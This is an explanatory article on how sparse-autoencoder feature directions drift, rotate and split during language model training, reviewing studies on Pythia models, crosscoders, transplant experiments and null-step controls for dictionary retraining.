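# How feature directions drift, rotate and split during neural network training

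## What is a feature direction, and how is its movement measured?

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in many thousands of small steps, and the network comes to represent properties of its input, such as a particular word, a plural noun or a sentence in French. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, call these properties *features*. They commonly suppose that each feature lies along one direction in the space of the network's internal values. Most of their work examines finished networks, but a smaller body of work follows features through training. Some of these studies report that a feature's direction keeps turning after its meaning has settled. The credibility of such a report depends on how the direction was measured, because researchers can't observe it directly. Instead, they fit a second model to the network's internal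 values, fit it again at a later point in training, decide which parts of the two fits correspond, and measure the angles between them.

### Activations, checkpoints and directions

For every token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a vector at each layer, called the token's *activation*. The vector has d entries, and in Pythia-410M, a small open model that recurs in this literature, d is 1,024. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the layers share one vector called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. The residual stream at a given layer therefore equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

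Inside a layer's feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the coordinate axes are meaningful there. No such operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, which matters for questions about how feature directions move. One could rotate the whole space, and rotate every component that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing what the network computes.

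A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one training step. The Pythia models come with 154 of them, saved at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Few other model families offer a comparable set. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists 609 checkpoints for each of Stanford's reproductions of GPT-2 and none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. This scarcity is the main reason so much of the evidence on feature movement comes from small and fairly old models.

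The idea that features are directions goes by the name of the *linear representation hypothesis*. In its strong form, an activation x is approximately a weighted sum,

x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the fixed direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature on the token at hand. A weaker form claims this for some features only. Barez and colleagues cite enough counterexamples, among them features that occupy curved surfaces or several dimensions at once, that they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation and not as a law. Networks also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as *superposition*. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be perpendicular to one another, so in superposition some features must overlap.

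### The sparse autoencoder

A network's weights contain no list of its features, so researchers estimate the directions from activations. Their usual instrument is the *sparse autoencoder*, also called a sparse dictionary, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few of many learned directions. It has F units, called *latents*, with F usually several times d. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, latent i computes

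fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + aᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, wᵢ is the latent's *encoder row*, aᵢ is a threshold term and b is an offset common to all latents (some versions omit the subtraction). The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + f_F(x)v_F

where vᵢ is the latent's *decoder column*. Training minimises the average over tokens of

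‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_F(x)).

The squared error term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second term penalizes every active latent, so that only a few fire on any one token. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Decoder columns are kept at length one during training, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all its f values and lengthening the columns to compensate. The encoder row determines on which tokens a latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder column is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Later designs keep these roles but replace the penalty with a learned firing threshold for each latent or with a fixed number of active latents per token. By a feature's direction, researchers nearly always mean the decoder column scaled to length one.

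A latent is an estimate of a feature and can differ from it. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with only the random seed changed often share fewer than half of their latents. Some of the apparent movement between checkpoints could therefore come from retraining the autoencoder.

### Two measurements: meaning and direction

Drift here means that a feature's direction changes while its meaning stays the same. Establishing drift therefore requires two separate measurements, one of the direction and one of the meaning.

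The common way to identify a latent's meaning is to look at the tokens on which it fires most strongly. Xu and colleagues take the top 25 and label them by hand. At Pythia's first checkpoint, one of their latents fires on the word "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm and cherish" and "landscape design firm". At the last checkpoint, its top examples are all companies, so a reader can tell that the meaning has narrowed. The method is subjective, as they acknowledge, and it covers only the strongest activations, so two latents with the same top 25 tokens can still differ on thousands of weaker ones.

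A numerical alternative compares the whole *firing pattern*. Run the same text through both checkpoints, record the activity f of the first latent and g of the second on every token, and compute

ρ = E[f g] / √(E[f²] E[g²])

where E is the average over tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use this quantity under the name of co-activation. It is 0 when the latents never fire together and 1 when their activities are proportional on every token. (The ordinary correlation coefficient subtracts the averages first, which makes little difference for latents that are silent most of the time.)

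*Cosine similarity* measures how closely the directions of the two decoder columns match. It is the inner product of the columns after each is scaled to length one. It equals 1 for identical directions, 0.77 for directions 40 degrees apart, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 for perpendicular directions.

Decoder cosine and co-activation do not constrain each other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even among autoencoders that reconstruct perfectly, two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0, or the reverse. For example, if one latent writes a direction on English text and another writes the same direction on French text, their decoder columns coincide but they never fire together. If two features always occur together with the same strength but have perpendicular directions, their latents have identical firing patterns and a cosine of 0. So the cosine between checkpoints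 does not show whether a feature kept its meaning.

Suvorikova and colleagues define a third comparison, based on how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed from the activation. If everything downstream is linear, the similarity of two latents' effects equals their co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. They compare two dictionaries for one fixed model. Across checkpoints, the later layers change too, and the plain decoder cosine doesn't account for that.

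### What counts as a large cosine

Random directions are often close together in two or three dimensions, but hardly ever in a thousand. If we take one direction as the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Since the coordinate itself averages zero, its standard deviation is 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,024. A latent whose column at an early checkpoint has a cosine of 0.5 with its final column has turned by 60 degrees, but that cosine is still about 16 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

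The chance level is higher when a researcher searches for the best match. If a latent from one checkpoint is compared with all F columns of another dictionary, and those columns are random, the highest cosine will be roughly √(2 ln F / d). With F = 32,768 and d = 1,024, that is 0.14, which is a slight overestimate. A nearest match with a cosine of 0.14, or an angle of 82 degrees, is therefore about as close as random vectors would produce.

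Both figures assume that directions are spread evenly over the space, but real ones may not be. In early checkpoints of one GPT-2 reproduction, Xu and colleagues found that randomly chosen activations had cosines close to 1 with each other, a state they call feature collapse. In such a space, a cosine of 0.5 could be meaningless. A safer baseline is the measured cosines between unrelated latents of the same two dictionaries. How low that baseline can go is limited by a classical inequality, which puts the total squared overlap among F directions of length one at no less than F(F − d)/d. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this inequality. For the sizes above, it gives a typical overlap of at least 0.031 per pair, almost exactly the random value.

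### Which latent corresponds to which

Before comparing directions across training, researchers must match latents that represent the same feature, such as latent 4,000 at step 10,000 and some latent at step 143,000. They do this in three ways, and the choice of method partly determines what they can find.

Keeping each latent's index from one checkpoint to the next is the matching method that takes the least compute. Xu and colleagues train a dictionary on the first checkpoint, then initialize each later checkpoint's dictionary with the previous one's weights (a *warm start*) and train it briefly. In their example on Pythia-410M, the first dictionary is trained on 300 million tokens and each later one on only 5 or 15 million. The method assumes that activations change so little between checkpoints that each latent can keep representing the same feature. Xu and colleagues support this with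 a theorem: if gradients never exceed G in size, and activations change at most L times as fast as weights, then one training step at learning rate η moves an activation by at most ηLG. But the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps between checkpoints, and their example has gaps of up to 5,000 steps, because after step 22,000 it uses only every fifth available checkpoint. They acknowledge that some latents switch features along the way and that strict tracking of early features is not feasible. Firing patterns are therefore needed to confirm that latents with the same index represent the same feature.

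A second approach trains the dictionaries separately and matches their latents afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) does this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with one dictionary for each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. With separate training, a latent cannot appear stable merely because it started from its predecessor's position. However, one-to-one matching assumes that each feature has one latent in each dictionary. This is doubtful because of the variation between random seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues relax the assumption by allowing a latent's weight to be split among several counterparts.

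The criterion for matching latents matters at least as much. If a researcher pairs latents by decoder cosine and discards pairs below 0.7, every remaining pair will have turned by less than 46 degrees, whatever happened in the network. A feature that turned by 80 degrees will look like one feature that disappeared and another that appeared. Pairing latents by firing pattern avoids this circularity because it doesn't use direction, but it cannot find a feature whose meaning changed while its direction stayed the same.

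The third way is to fit one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use such a *crosscoder* on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. Writing xᶜ for the activation of a token at checkpoint c, the crosscoder computes

fᵢ = ReLU(sum over c of wᵢᶜ · xᶜ + aᵢ)

x̂ᶜ = bᶜ + f₁v₁ᶜ + f₂v₂ᶜ + …

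Each checkpoint has its own encoder rows and decoder columns, but the activity fᵢ is a single number per token, shared by all checkpoints. The loss sums the squared errors at all checkpoints and penalizes each latent by its activity times the summed lengths of its decoder columns. These lengths can vary, so if a latent's column is long at the late checkpoint and nearly zero at the early one, the feature was probably absent early on. When neither column is near zero, the angle between them measures how far the feature's direction moved.

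A crosscoder needs no separate step to match features across checkpoints, because it gives each latent the same firing pattern at every checkpoint. It therefore cannot detect a change of meaning within one latent. A feature that narrows over training, like the "firm" example, has to appear as two or more latents, or as one latent whose firing pattern is a compromise between the early and late ones. Dictionaries that span checkpoints also need many parameters. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which fits them to Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix (the weights that turn final activations into scores for the next token), reports that they are not parameter-efficient, because every checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder.

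### A direction that turns while its meaning stays

A feature can change direction and still mean the same thing. A network with two-dimensional activations is enough to show how.

Suppose that at an early checkpoint the feature's direction is (1, 0) and another feature's is (0, 1). The detector has encoder row (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs the activation's first coordinate minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Token P contains the feature with strength 2 and has activation (2, 1). Token Q does not contain it and has activation (0, −2). Further training rotates both feature directions, the encoder row and the activations 40 degrees counterclockwise, so the feature's direction and the encoder row both become (0.77, 0.64).

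| | Token P (feature present) | Token Q (feature absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Early activation | (2, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Late activation | (0.89, 2.05) | (1.29, −1.53) |
| Early detector, early activation | 1.5 | 0 |
| Turned detector, late activation | 1.5 | 0 |
| Early detector, late activation | 0.39 | 0.79 |

The cosine between the old and the new direction is 0.77. The feature still fires by the same amount on every token, because an inner product does not change when both of its vectors rotate together. If a later layer took the inner product of the activation with (1, 1), it got 3 for token P, and it still gets 3 once its weights have also turned by 40 degrees. The network's output is therefore the same for every input. The readings go wrong only in the last row of the table, where the early detector is applied to late activations and responds more strongly to the token without the feature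 than to the token with it.

Something close to this happens in a real network. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) trains a linear autoencoder on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Its hidden layer has two dimensions, so the representations can be plotted directly. Between steps 16,000 and 100,000, the hidden representations of ten sample digits approximately rotate.

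The feature could also have turned alone. If the other feature stays at (0, 1) and only the first one moves, to (0.77, 0.64), the two directions overlap. A detector along (0.77, 0.64) would then pick up part of the other feature, an error that Shi and colleagues call cross-talk. But a detector with encoder row (1.31, 0) ignores the other feature entirely and returns the old values, 1.5 for P and 0 for Q. Its decoder column has turned by 40 degrees while its encoder row has only grown longer, so a study that compared encoder rows would find no turn. With two features in two dimensions, a detector can always be perpendicular to the feature it should ignore. With tens of thousands of features in 1,024 dimensions, it cannot be perpendicular to all the others, and a feature that turns by itself changes its cross-talk with many of them. A rotation common to all features leaves every overlap unchanged.

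## Does a direction keep moving after its meaning has settled?

In the two-dimensional example, the feature kept its meaning through a 40-degree turn by design. The most direct evidence from real language models comes from three studies of the Pythia models. One uses a chain of warm-started dictionaries, another uses separately trained dictionaries, and the third uses a crosscoder. All three report directions that keep turning after meanings have largely settled. They differ on how much of the turning happens late, and none gives a figure for how far a typical feature turns once its meaning is stable.

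### Movement toward the final direction

Xu and colleagues call their chain of warm-started dictionaries SAE-Track. Their main results come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M. For every latent, they compute the cosine between its decoder column at each checkpoint and its column at the last checkpoint. These cosines vary widely and tend to be low at early checkpoints, and the whole distribution moves toward 1 over training.

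The cosine for an individual latent is low or flat at first, then climbs quickly, then levels off at a high value. Xu and colleagues conclude that most feature directions drift significantly, contrary to the assumption that they become fixed early. However, their evidence consists of plots. The paper doesn't report the average angle, the share of latents that turned by more than a given amount, or the step at which the typical latent levels off.

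Part of the pattern is also unavoidable, because a direction's cosine with its own final position has to reach 1 at the final checkpoint. Suppose a direction wanders at a constant pace, so that the expected cosine between two of its positions halves for every 40,000 steps between them. Its expected cosine with the final direction is then about 0.09 at step 1,000, 0.25 at step 63,000, 0.5 at step 103,000 and 1 at step 143,000. The curve rises throughout even though the direction moves as fast at the end as at the beginning, so a rising curve is not evidence of convergence. The plateau is better evidence, because constant wandering would make the curve steepest at the end. Measuring cosines between checkpoints a fixed number of steps apart would avoid the problem, because it wouldn't compare every checkpoint with the final one.

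### Dating a feature's meaning

Showing that a direction moves after its meaning has settled requires knowing when the meaning settled. Xu and colleagues call a feature *formed* once it has the meaning it keeps until the end of training. Latents that respond to the same word from the first checkpoint to the last count as formed throughout. Latents that shift from one meaning to another, or that begin as noise and become interpretable, count as formed from the checkpoint where they reach their final meaning.

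Xu and colleagues then plot the paths of randomly sampled decoder columns across checkpoints and color each path dark red from the point where the feature is formed. The columns still move noticeably after that point. This is the paper's central result on drift, and the researchers find it counter-intuitive. They interpret it to mean that individual features keep adjusting their positions while the network as a whole approaches equilibrium, and that directions stabilize fully only late in training.

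The strength of this evidence depends on the hand-assigned labels, and Xu and colleagues need the final checkpoint to decide when a feature was formed. A latent's direction might turn because its weaker activations changed while its top examples stayed alike. The apparent drift would then be a slow change of meaning. The result is also qualitative. It shows that formed features move visibly, but any refitted dictionary would show some movement.

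The paper contains a second way to date a feature's formation, one that doesn't need hand labels for each checkpoint. Take the 25 tokens, in their contexts, on which a latent fires most strongly at the final checkpoint. Run them through an earlier checkpoint t and compute

M(t) = (average cosine between the activations of these 25 tokens) − (average cosine between the activations of random tokens).

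M is high when the model already represents the 25 tokens similarly. Latents for a single word score high from the first checkpoint, presumably because different occurrences of one word begin with the same embedding. Latents for a broader concept, such as user authentication, start low, rise gradually and then level off.

M uses cosines between activations, which don't change when the whole space rotates, so it can stay flat while every direction turns. If M levelled off well before the cosine to the final direction did, that would support the idea that directions keep drifting after their meanings settle, without anyone having to judge what the features mean. Xu and colleagues show both curves and point out that both have three phases, but they don't compare the timing feature by feature, so the size of the delay between meaning and direction in their data is unknown.

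Xu and colleagues find the same pattern at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 of Pythia-410M, in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, and in reproductions of GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million parameters. The main exception is the smaller GPT-2, where the early collapse of all activations toward one direction disrupts the tracking. They also ran the chain backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and got similar curves. The order of the dictionaries is therefore unlikely to cause the pattern, but this test doesn't measure how far retraining alone would move a column.

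### Firing patterns that settle early

*Features have life history. And we should care* uses neither hand labels, the weakest part of SAE-Track, nor warm starts, which make each dictionary depend on the one before it. The researchers trained a separate dictionary for each of the checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Each dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and only the 32 most active latents can fire on any token.

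The researchers matched latents by running the same 20,000 token positions through neighbouring checkpoints and correlating the firing patterns. An assignment algorithm then picked the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and the researchers discarded every pair with a correlation below 0.5. They treated each chain of accepted pairs as one feature's history. They ignored latents that fire on fewer than 0.5% of positions, so a feature for a rare word would usually not appear.

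The results on direction cover only persistent carriers, the paper's term for latents whose chain holds at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M has 51 of them out of 2,408 latents active at the end of training, and Pythia-410M has 49 out of 4,114. The researchers compared each carrier's firing pattern and decoder column with their final versions.

By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the firing patterns already correlate highly with the final ones. The decoder cosines at that point are close to chance, and they rise over the rest of training. At step 1,000 the model itself is still poor. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, exceeds 5 nats in Pythia-160M, against about 2.9 at the end. (A nat is the unit that results from using the natural logarithm.)

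An appendix compares each checkpoint with its neighbour instead of with the final one, which removes the endpoint problem. By step 1,000, the change in firing patterns has fallen to within 5% of its level at the end of training, while the change in direction keeps shrinking over the whole run. But the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, from 1,000 to 40,000 steps apart, so these numbers are not rates of movement.

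The carriers' firing patterns are stable partly because of how the researchers chose them. To be a carrier, a latent must have a firing pattern that correlates at 0.5 or more across several pairs of consecutive checkpoints, so a feature whose meaning kept changing would be excluded. The selection puts no such condition on direction. The experiment therefore identifies drift in about a hundred latents, whose decoder columns changed almost completely while their firing patterns stayed similar for most of training. It doesn't establish that features in general settle their meaning before their direction.

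It is unclear whether the columns changed because the model did. The dictionaries were trained independently, on only 256,000 activations (4,000 batches of 64), about a thousandth of the 300 million used to train the first SAE-Track dictionary. A poorly estimated column at step 1,000 would also have a near-chance cosine with the final one.

The paper offers another argument that meaning comes first. A simple classifier predicts which latents will be carriers at the end of training, using six statistics of each latent's firing at step 1,000. Given one future carrier and one other latent, it ranks the carrier higher about four times in five, but only 4 of the 37 latents it ranks highest in Pythia-160M are carriers. The strongest predictor is how broadly a latent fires. The researchers report no classifier based on decoder columns, so it remains unclear whether early directions also predict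 which latents become carriers.

### Putting the old directions back

A cosine compares two dictionary columns but doesn't measure the model's behavior. *Features have life history. And we should care* tests whether the change of direction affects that behavior by transplanting old directions into the final dictionaries. Every carrier gets its decoder column from step 1,000 and keeps its final encoder row, so it fires on the same tokens as before but adds its old direction to the reconstruction. The paper measures how much the final model's loss rises above its level with the unaltered dictionaries in place, and compares this with the effect of removing the carriers altogether.

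| Change to the carriers in the final dictionaries | Added loss, Pythia-160M (nats) | Added loss, Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Use their step-1,000 decoder columns | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Use their step-1,000 encoder rows | 0.58 | 0.44 |

An added loss of 0.9 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 2.5, so the old directions do slightly worse than using no direction.

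A short calculation makes this less surprising. When a carrier fires with activity f, it should contribute f·v, where v is its final direction. Removing it leaves an error of length f, or f² when squared. Using the old direction u instead leaves the error f·v − f·u, whose square is

2f²(1 − cos(u, v)).

If u and v are perpendicular, this error is 2f², twice the error from removal. The two errors are equal at a cosine of 0.5, so an old direction more than 60 degrees from the new one harms the reconstruction more than removing the latent would. The calculation can't predict the exact figures, because loss doesn't grow in proportion to squared error and the calculation treats latents one at a time. It also assumes that removal sets a latent's activity to zero, as the paper's methods section describes, but the results section describes replacing activities with their average. Still, with cosines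 near chance, we should roughly expect old directions to raise the loss at least as much as removal does.

The test does exclude the possibility that the two dictionaries merely have different columns for the same feature and either would work in the model. If that were so, the old columns would have worked about as well as the new ones, but the later layers of the finished model clearly can't use what the old columns write.

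The researchers go further and argue that the slow adjustment of decoder directions accounts for most of the carriers' importance, since old decoder columns do more damage than old encoder rows. This comparison supports their claim less than it appears to, because the two kinds of damage arise differently. A latent with an outdated encoder row may fail to fire, in which case another latent takes its place among the 32 active ones, whereas a latent with an outdated decoder column fires as usual and writes the wrong vector every time. The difference in damage therefore doesn't show how much of the carriers' importance comes from detection and how much from direction. The encoder result does agree with the earlier two-dimensional example, in which a detector worked on the activations of its own checkpoint but failed on later ones.

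The most important open possibility is that the network's whole activation space rotated between steps 1,000 and 143,000, turning all the features together. Every old column would then be wrong by the same rotation, and the transplant would fail badly even though no feature had moved relative to any other. Applying that rotation to the old columns would make them work again, which one could test by estimating the rotation from latents that are not carriers, a procedure called Procrustes alignment, and repeating the transplant with the rotated columns. The paper reports no such test. Its result therefore supports the claim that directions from step 1,000 don't work unchanged in the finished model, but it doesn't distinguish a feature that moved by itself from one that moved with everything else.

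Several details limit how much the numbers themselves can show:

- In Pythia-160M, the 95% interval for the cost of removal runs from 0.51 to 1.26 nats, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.96 means nothing. In Pythia-410M the interval is 0.48 to 0.56, and the transplant's 0.61 lies above it, but the paper gives no interval for the transplant.
- At step 1,000, only 37 of the 51 carriers in the smaller model and 29 of the 49 in the larger one exist. The description of the transplant doesn't explain which old columns the other carriers received.
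- Nearly all the cost of removal in Pythia-160M comes from carriers that are hard to interpret, many of which fire on encoding errors and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Removing the 19 carriers with low-confidence labels costs 0.91 nats. Removing the 32 with clearer labels costs 0.001, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17. The transplant may therefore say little about the features that people can read.
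- The dictionary for the last layer of Pythia-160M fails late in training. Substituting its reconstruction for the layer does more damage than substituting the layer's average activation.

For these reasons, the Pythia-410M figures are the safer of the two sets to rely on. Even in that set, the main finding is that using old directions is about as bad as using none, and the additional 0.09 nats is too small to interpret.

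### A turn near step 1,000

Seven checkpoints give a coarse picture, with none between steps 1,000 and 10,000. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) fits crosscoders to 32 checkpoints at once, including all 20 that Pythia offers before step 10,000. It studies Pythia-160M at layer 6 and Pythia-6.9B at layer 16, and trains each crosscoder on 800 million tokens. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 latents, and the one for Pythia-6.9B has 32,768. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder's sparsity and explained variance are comparable to those of a dictionary trained for that checkpoint alone.

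A crosscoder latent's meaning is constant across checkpoints by construction, so its constancy doesn't show that the feature is present at every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues tested whether the length of a decoder column indicates how strongly a feature is present. They trained linear classifiers on each checkpoint's activations to predict whether a given latent fires. The classifiers make few errors where the decoder column is long, and the correlation between length and error averages −0.87. So at checkpoints with long columns, the model's activations do contain the information needed to predict when the shared latent fires.

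Most latents fall into two groups based on their column lengths. *Initialization features* exist in the untrained network, drop and recover around step 128, and then fade. *Emergent features* begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later times. Most emergent features then last. Their columns exceed a length threshold at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, which is close to the maximum because only 21 checkpoints (66%) come at step 1,000 or later. More complex features tend to peak later, though the correlation between peak time and complexity, which a language model scored from 1 to 5, is a modest 0.31.

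The paper covers direction in only one paragraph and one plot, both for Pythia-160M. The plot shows how strongly a latent's column at one checkpoint projects onto its column at another, averaged over emergent features. Ge and colleagues describe a turning point at step 1,000 for most features, with directions before it nearly perpendicular to those after it. They report that features then rotate more gradually, and that final directions have "notable cosine similarities" to those just after step 1,000, but they don't give the values in the text. They repeated their analysis of column lengths on other random seeds, a GPT-2 reproduction and different text, but don't report doing so for direction.

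The sharp turn, with near-perpendicular directions across step 1,000, may reflect emergent features forming more than rotating. These features hardly exist before that step, so their columns there are short. The crosscoder's design keeps such columns slightly above zero length, so they still have a direction even though the model barely represents the feature. The gradual rotation that follows counts as drift, but its size is also uncertain because all 32 columns of a latent start from identical values when the crosscoder begins training. Some of the similarity between late columns could be left over from that start.

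In an appendix, Ge and colleagues examined a feature that fires on long stretches of repeated text. They searched crosscoders of several sizes for decoder columns with a cosine above 0.7 to this feature's direction. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, they found almost exactly one active latent that met this threshold, though not always the same one. This suggests the feature's direction stayed within about 45 degrees of a single reference from step 2,000 to the end of training. It is only one example, and the search would have missed anything that turned further.

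The timing helps reconcile the crosscoder results with the transplant experiment. Step 1,000 is in the middle of a reorganization that other measurements also detect. *Learning to Read Out*, for instance, finds that the unembedding matrices of three Pythia models change most between steps 512 and 1,600. A direction's similarity to its final version could easily be near chance at step 1,000, even if the two already resembled each other by step 2,000 or 3,000. If so, much of the turning that *Features have life history. And we should care* attributes to the remaining 99% of training may take place soon after step 1,000. That study has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so its data can't confirm this or rule it out.

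### Agreement, and the scale of the models

All three studies found that directions are still changing when the features' firing is already recognizable, and that the change slows as training goes on. They differ on how much change remains late in training. Xu and colleagues emphasize significant drift that ends only late in training, while Ge and colleagues emphasize how much of the early direction survives. Without published angles, it's hard to know whether these findings conflict. For example, a feature that ends 50 degrees from its direction at step 2,000 has drifted a long way, but its cosine of 0.64 with that earlier direction is still far above chance in 768 dimensions, the size of Pythia-160M's activations.

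The studies are also less independent than you might expect from their number. All of them use Pythia models and sparse dictionaries, and only SAE-Track also reports post-formation drift in another model family, GPT-2.

Some support comes from Wilam's *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), which doesn't use a dictionary. Wilam follows 169 pieces of Python grammar, such as the keyword "for", through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each one, he identifies the 5% of feed-forward neurons that respond most to it. He builds every set of test prompts twice to separate real change from measurement noise. At a single trained checkpoint, about 16% of the identified neurons differ between the two versions.

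For the 16 of 169 items where grammar determines or strongly constrains the next token, the loss can measure whether behavior has settled. At most of these positions, it stops falling within the first 4% of training. The neurons never settle, and near the end of training about 30% of a typical set is replaced over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, beyond what the noise explains. Removing the current set at the end of training raises the loss by 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons. Removing the set measured at 4% of training raises it by 0.14 nats more, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so the old neurons can't be distinguished from random ones.

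This resembles the transplant result, except that neurons rather than directions become outdated. But a common rotation can't account for the turnover that Wilam measures, because if the network rotated its residual stream and adjusted all its weights to match, every feed-forward neuron would fire exactly as before. However, a change in which neurons respond to a keyword doesn't imply that the keyword's direction in the residual stream has turned. The study also covers only one training run of one model.

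All this evidence comes from small models. The largest had 1.4 billion parameters in SAE-Track, 410 million in the transplant experiment, and 160 million in the crosscoder's direction plot. The published crosscoder results for a 6.9-billion-parameter model include column lengths but not directions.

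## How much of the movement comes from retraining the dictionary?

SAE-Track and *Features have life history. And we should care* train the dictionary again at each new checkpoint, and this training moves columns even when the model stays the same. Some of the movement is random, because each round of training draws different tokens in a different order, and some is systematic, because a dictionary that hadn't finished learning at one checkpoint keeps improving at the next. A dictionary can also move from one set of directions to another when both reconstruct the activations about equally well. Applying one frozen dictionary to every checkpoint would avoid retraining, but it would provide no new columns to compare.

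### Refitting a dictionary to an unchanged model

The direct way to measure this confound is to repeat the retraining while the model stays fixed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* is a release of weights and data for an anonymous 2026 paper under review, *Retraining Is the Confound*. It applies the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Here the task is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The procedure has four steps:

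1. Train a dictionary on the base model's activations at one layer.
2. Fine-tune the model and save checkpoints. At each one, warm-start the dictionary from its predecessor, retrain it by a fixed recipe, and record the cosine between each latent's old and new columns.
3. Return to the base dictionary and run the same recipe on activations from the base model, whose weights stay frozen. Any movement in this *null step* comes from retraining.
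4. Repeat the null step with other random seeds to see how much it varies, and run several null steps in a row to see whether the movement accumulates.

The release contains five fine-tuning chains at layers 6, 12, 18 and 23, with 112 dictionaries in all. One chain uses supervised fine-tuning and four use reinforcement learning, including one with shuffled labels. The control at each layer consists of one main null step, 11 or 12 repeats with other seeds (the release gives both numbers), and three null chains of seven steps.

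The description of the release gives one result in numbers. For dictionaries at layer 18 with the JumpReLU activation function, which gives each latent its own learned firing threshold, it reports a "raw share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% "after dividing out frozen latents". It doesn't define the share. But both figures can be recomputed from a table of decoder cosines and fractions of dead latents, so the most natural reading is

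share = (average of 1 − cosine in the null steps) / (average of 1 − cosine in the real chain).

On this reading, retraining the dictionary on an unchanged model moves its columns 95.1% as much as retraining it on the fine-tuned checkpoints does. This reading also explains the adjustment, because a latent that never fires receives no updates, so its column stays still and lowers the average movement. Dividing each average by the fraction of live latents removes this effect. For the share to drop from 95.1% to 91.3%, the live fraction must have been about 4% lower in the real chain than in the null steps. Either share would leave less than a tenth of the measured movement for fine-tuning to explain.

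That result covers only one layer and one type of dictionary in one base model, and the paper hasn't finished peer review. The seeds vary the dictionary but not the fine-tuning run, so all the real chains come from the same sequence of model checkpoints. The release excludes layer 23 from its conclusions because no dictionary reconstructs that layer acceptably. Most importantly, the 95% figure can't be applied to pretraining. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pretraining does, so the same amount of movement from retraining the dictionary makes up a larger share of the total in fine-tuning.

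In fine-tuning studies, the text often changes along with the model, a further complication that Pythia studies mostly avoid. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal for interpretability research, addresses this with *stage-wise diffing*. The researchers fine-tune a dictionary on the new text and on the new model in different orders, and follow its latents along each route. When only the text changes in a stage, the model stays the same, so any movement of the latents in that stage comes from the new text or from retraining the dictionary.

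### Subtracting the null from the measured movement

The model may have moved a good deal even if retraining accounts for most of the measured movement. Suppose a latent's column has a cosine of 0.80 with its predecessor (an angle of 37 degrees), and null steps give an average cosine of 0.84 (33 degrees). Using 1 − cosine, the measured movement is 0.20 and the null movement is 0.16, so retraining's share is 80%.

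Subtracting one angle from the other would leave 4 degrees for the model, but that is far too little. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the turn caused by the model and the random turn caused by retraining are almost perpendicular to each other, and then it is their cosines that multiply:

cos(measured angle) ≈ cos(model's turn) × cos(retraining's turn).

The model's turn therefore has a cosine of 0.80 / 0.84 = 0.95, which is an angle of 18 degrees. If dictionary retraining's share were 95.1% and the measured cosine were still 0.80, the model would still turn about 9 degrees.

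The estimate is sensitive to the null cosine. If that cosine varies between 0.82 and 0.86 across seeds, the rotation attributed to the model could be anywhere from 13 to 22 degrees, which is a good reason to run a dozen null steps instead of one.

Over many checkpoints, the answer also depends on whether the movement from retraining accumulates. Suppose a null step turns a column by 8 degrees, a cosine of 0.99. If each step turns it in a fresh random direction, the expected cosine with the starting point after 56 steps is 0.99^56, or 0.57, which is a turn of 55 degrees. If the column only jitters around a fixed position, the cosine stays near 0.99. These cases look the same after one null step, so a chain of real checkpoints should be compared with a null chain of the same length.

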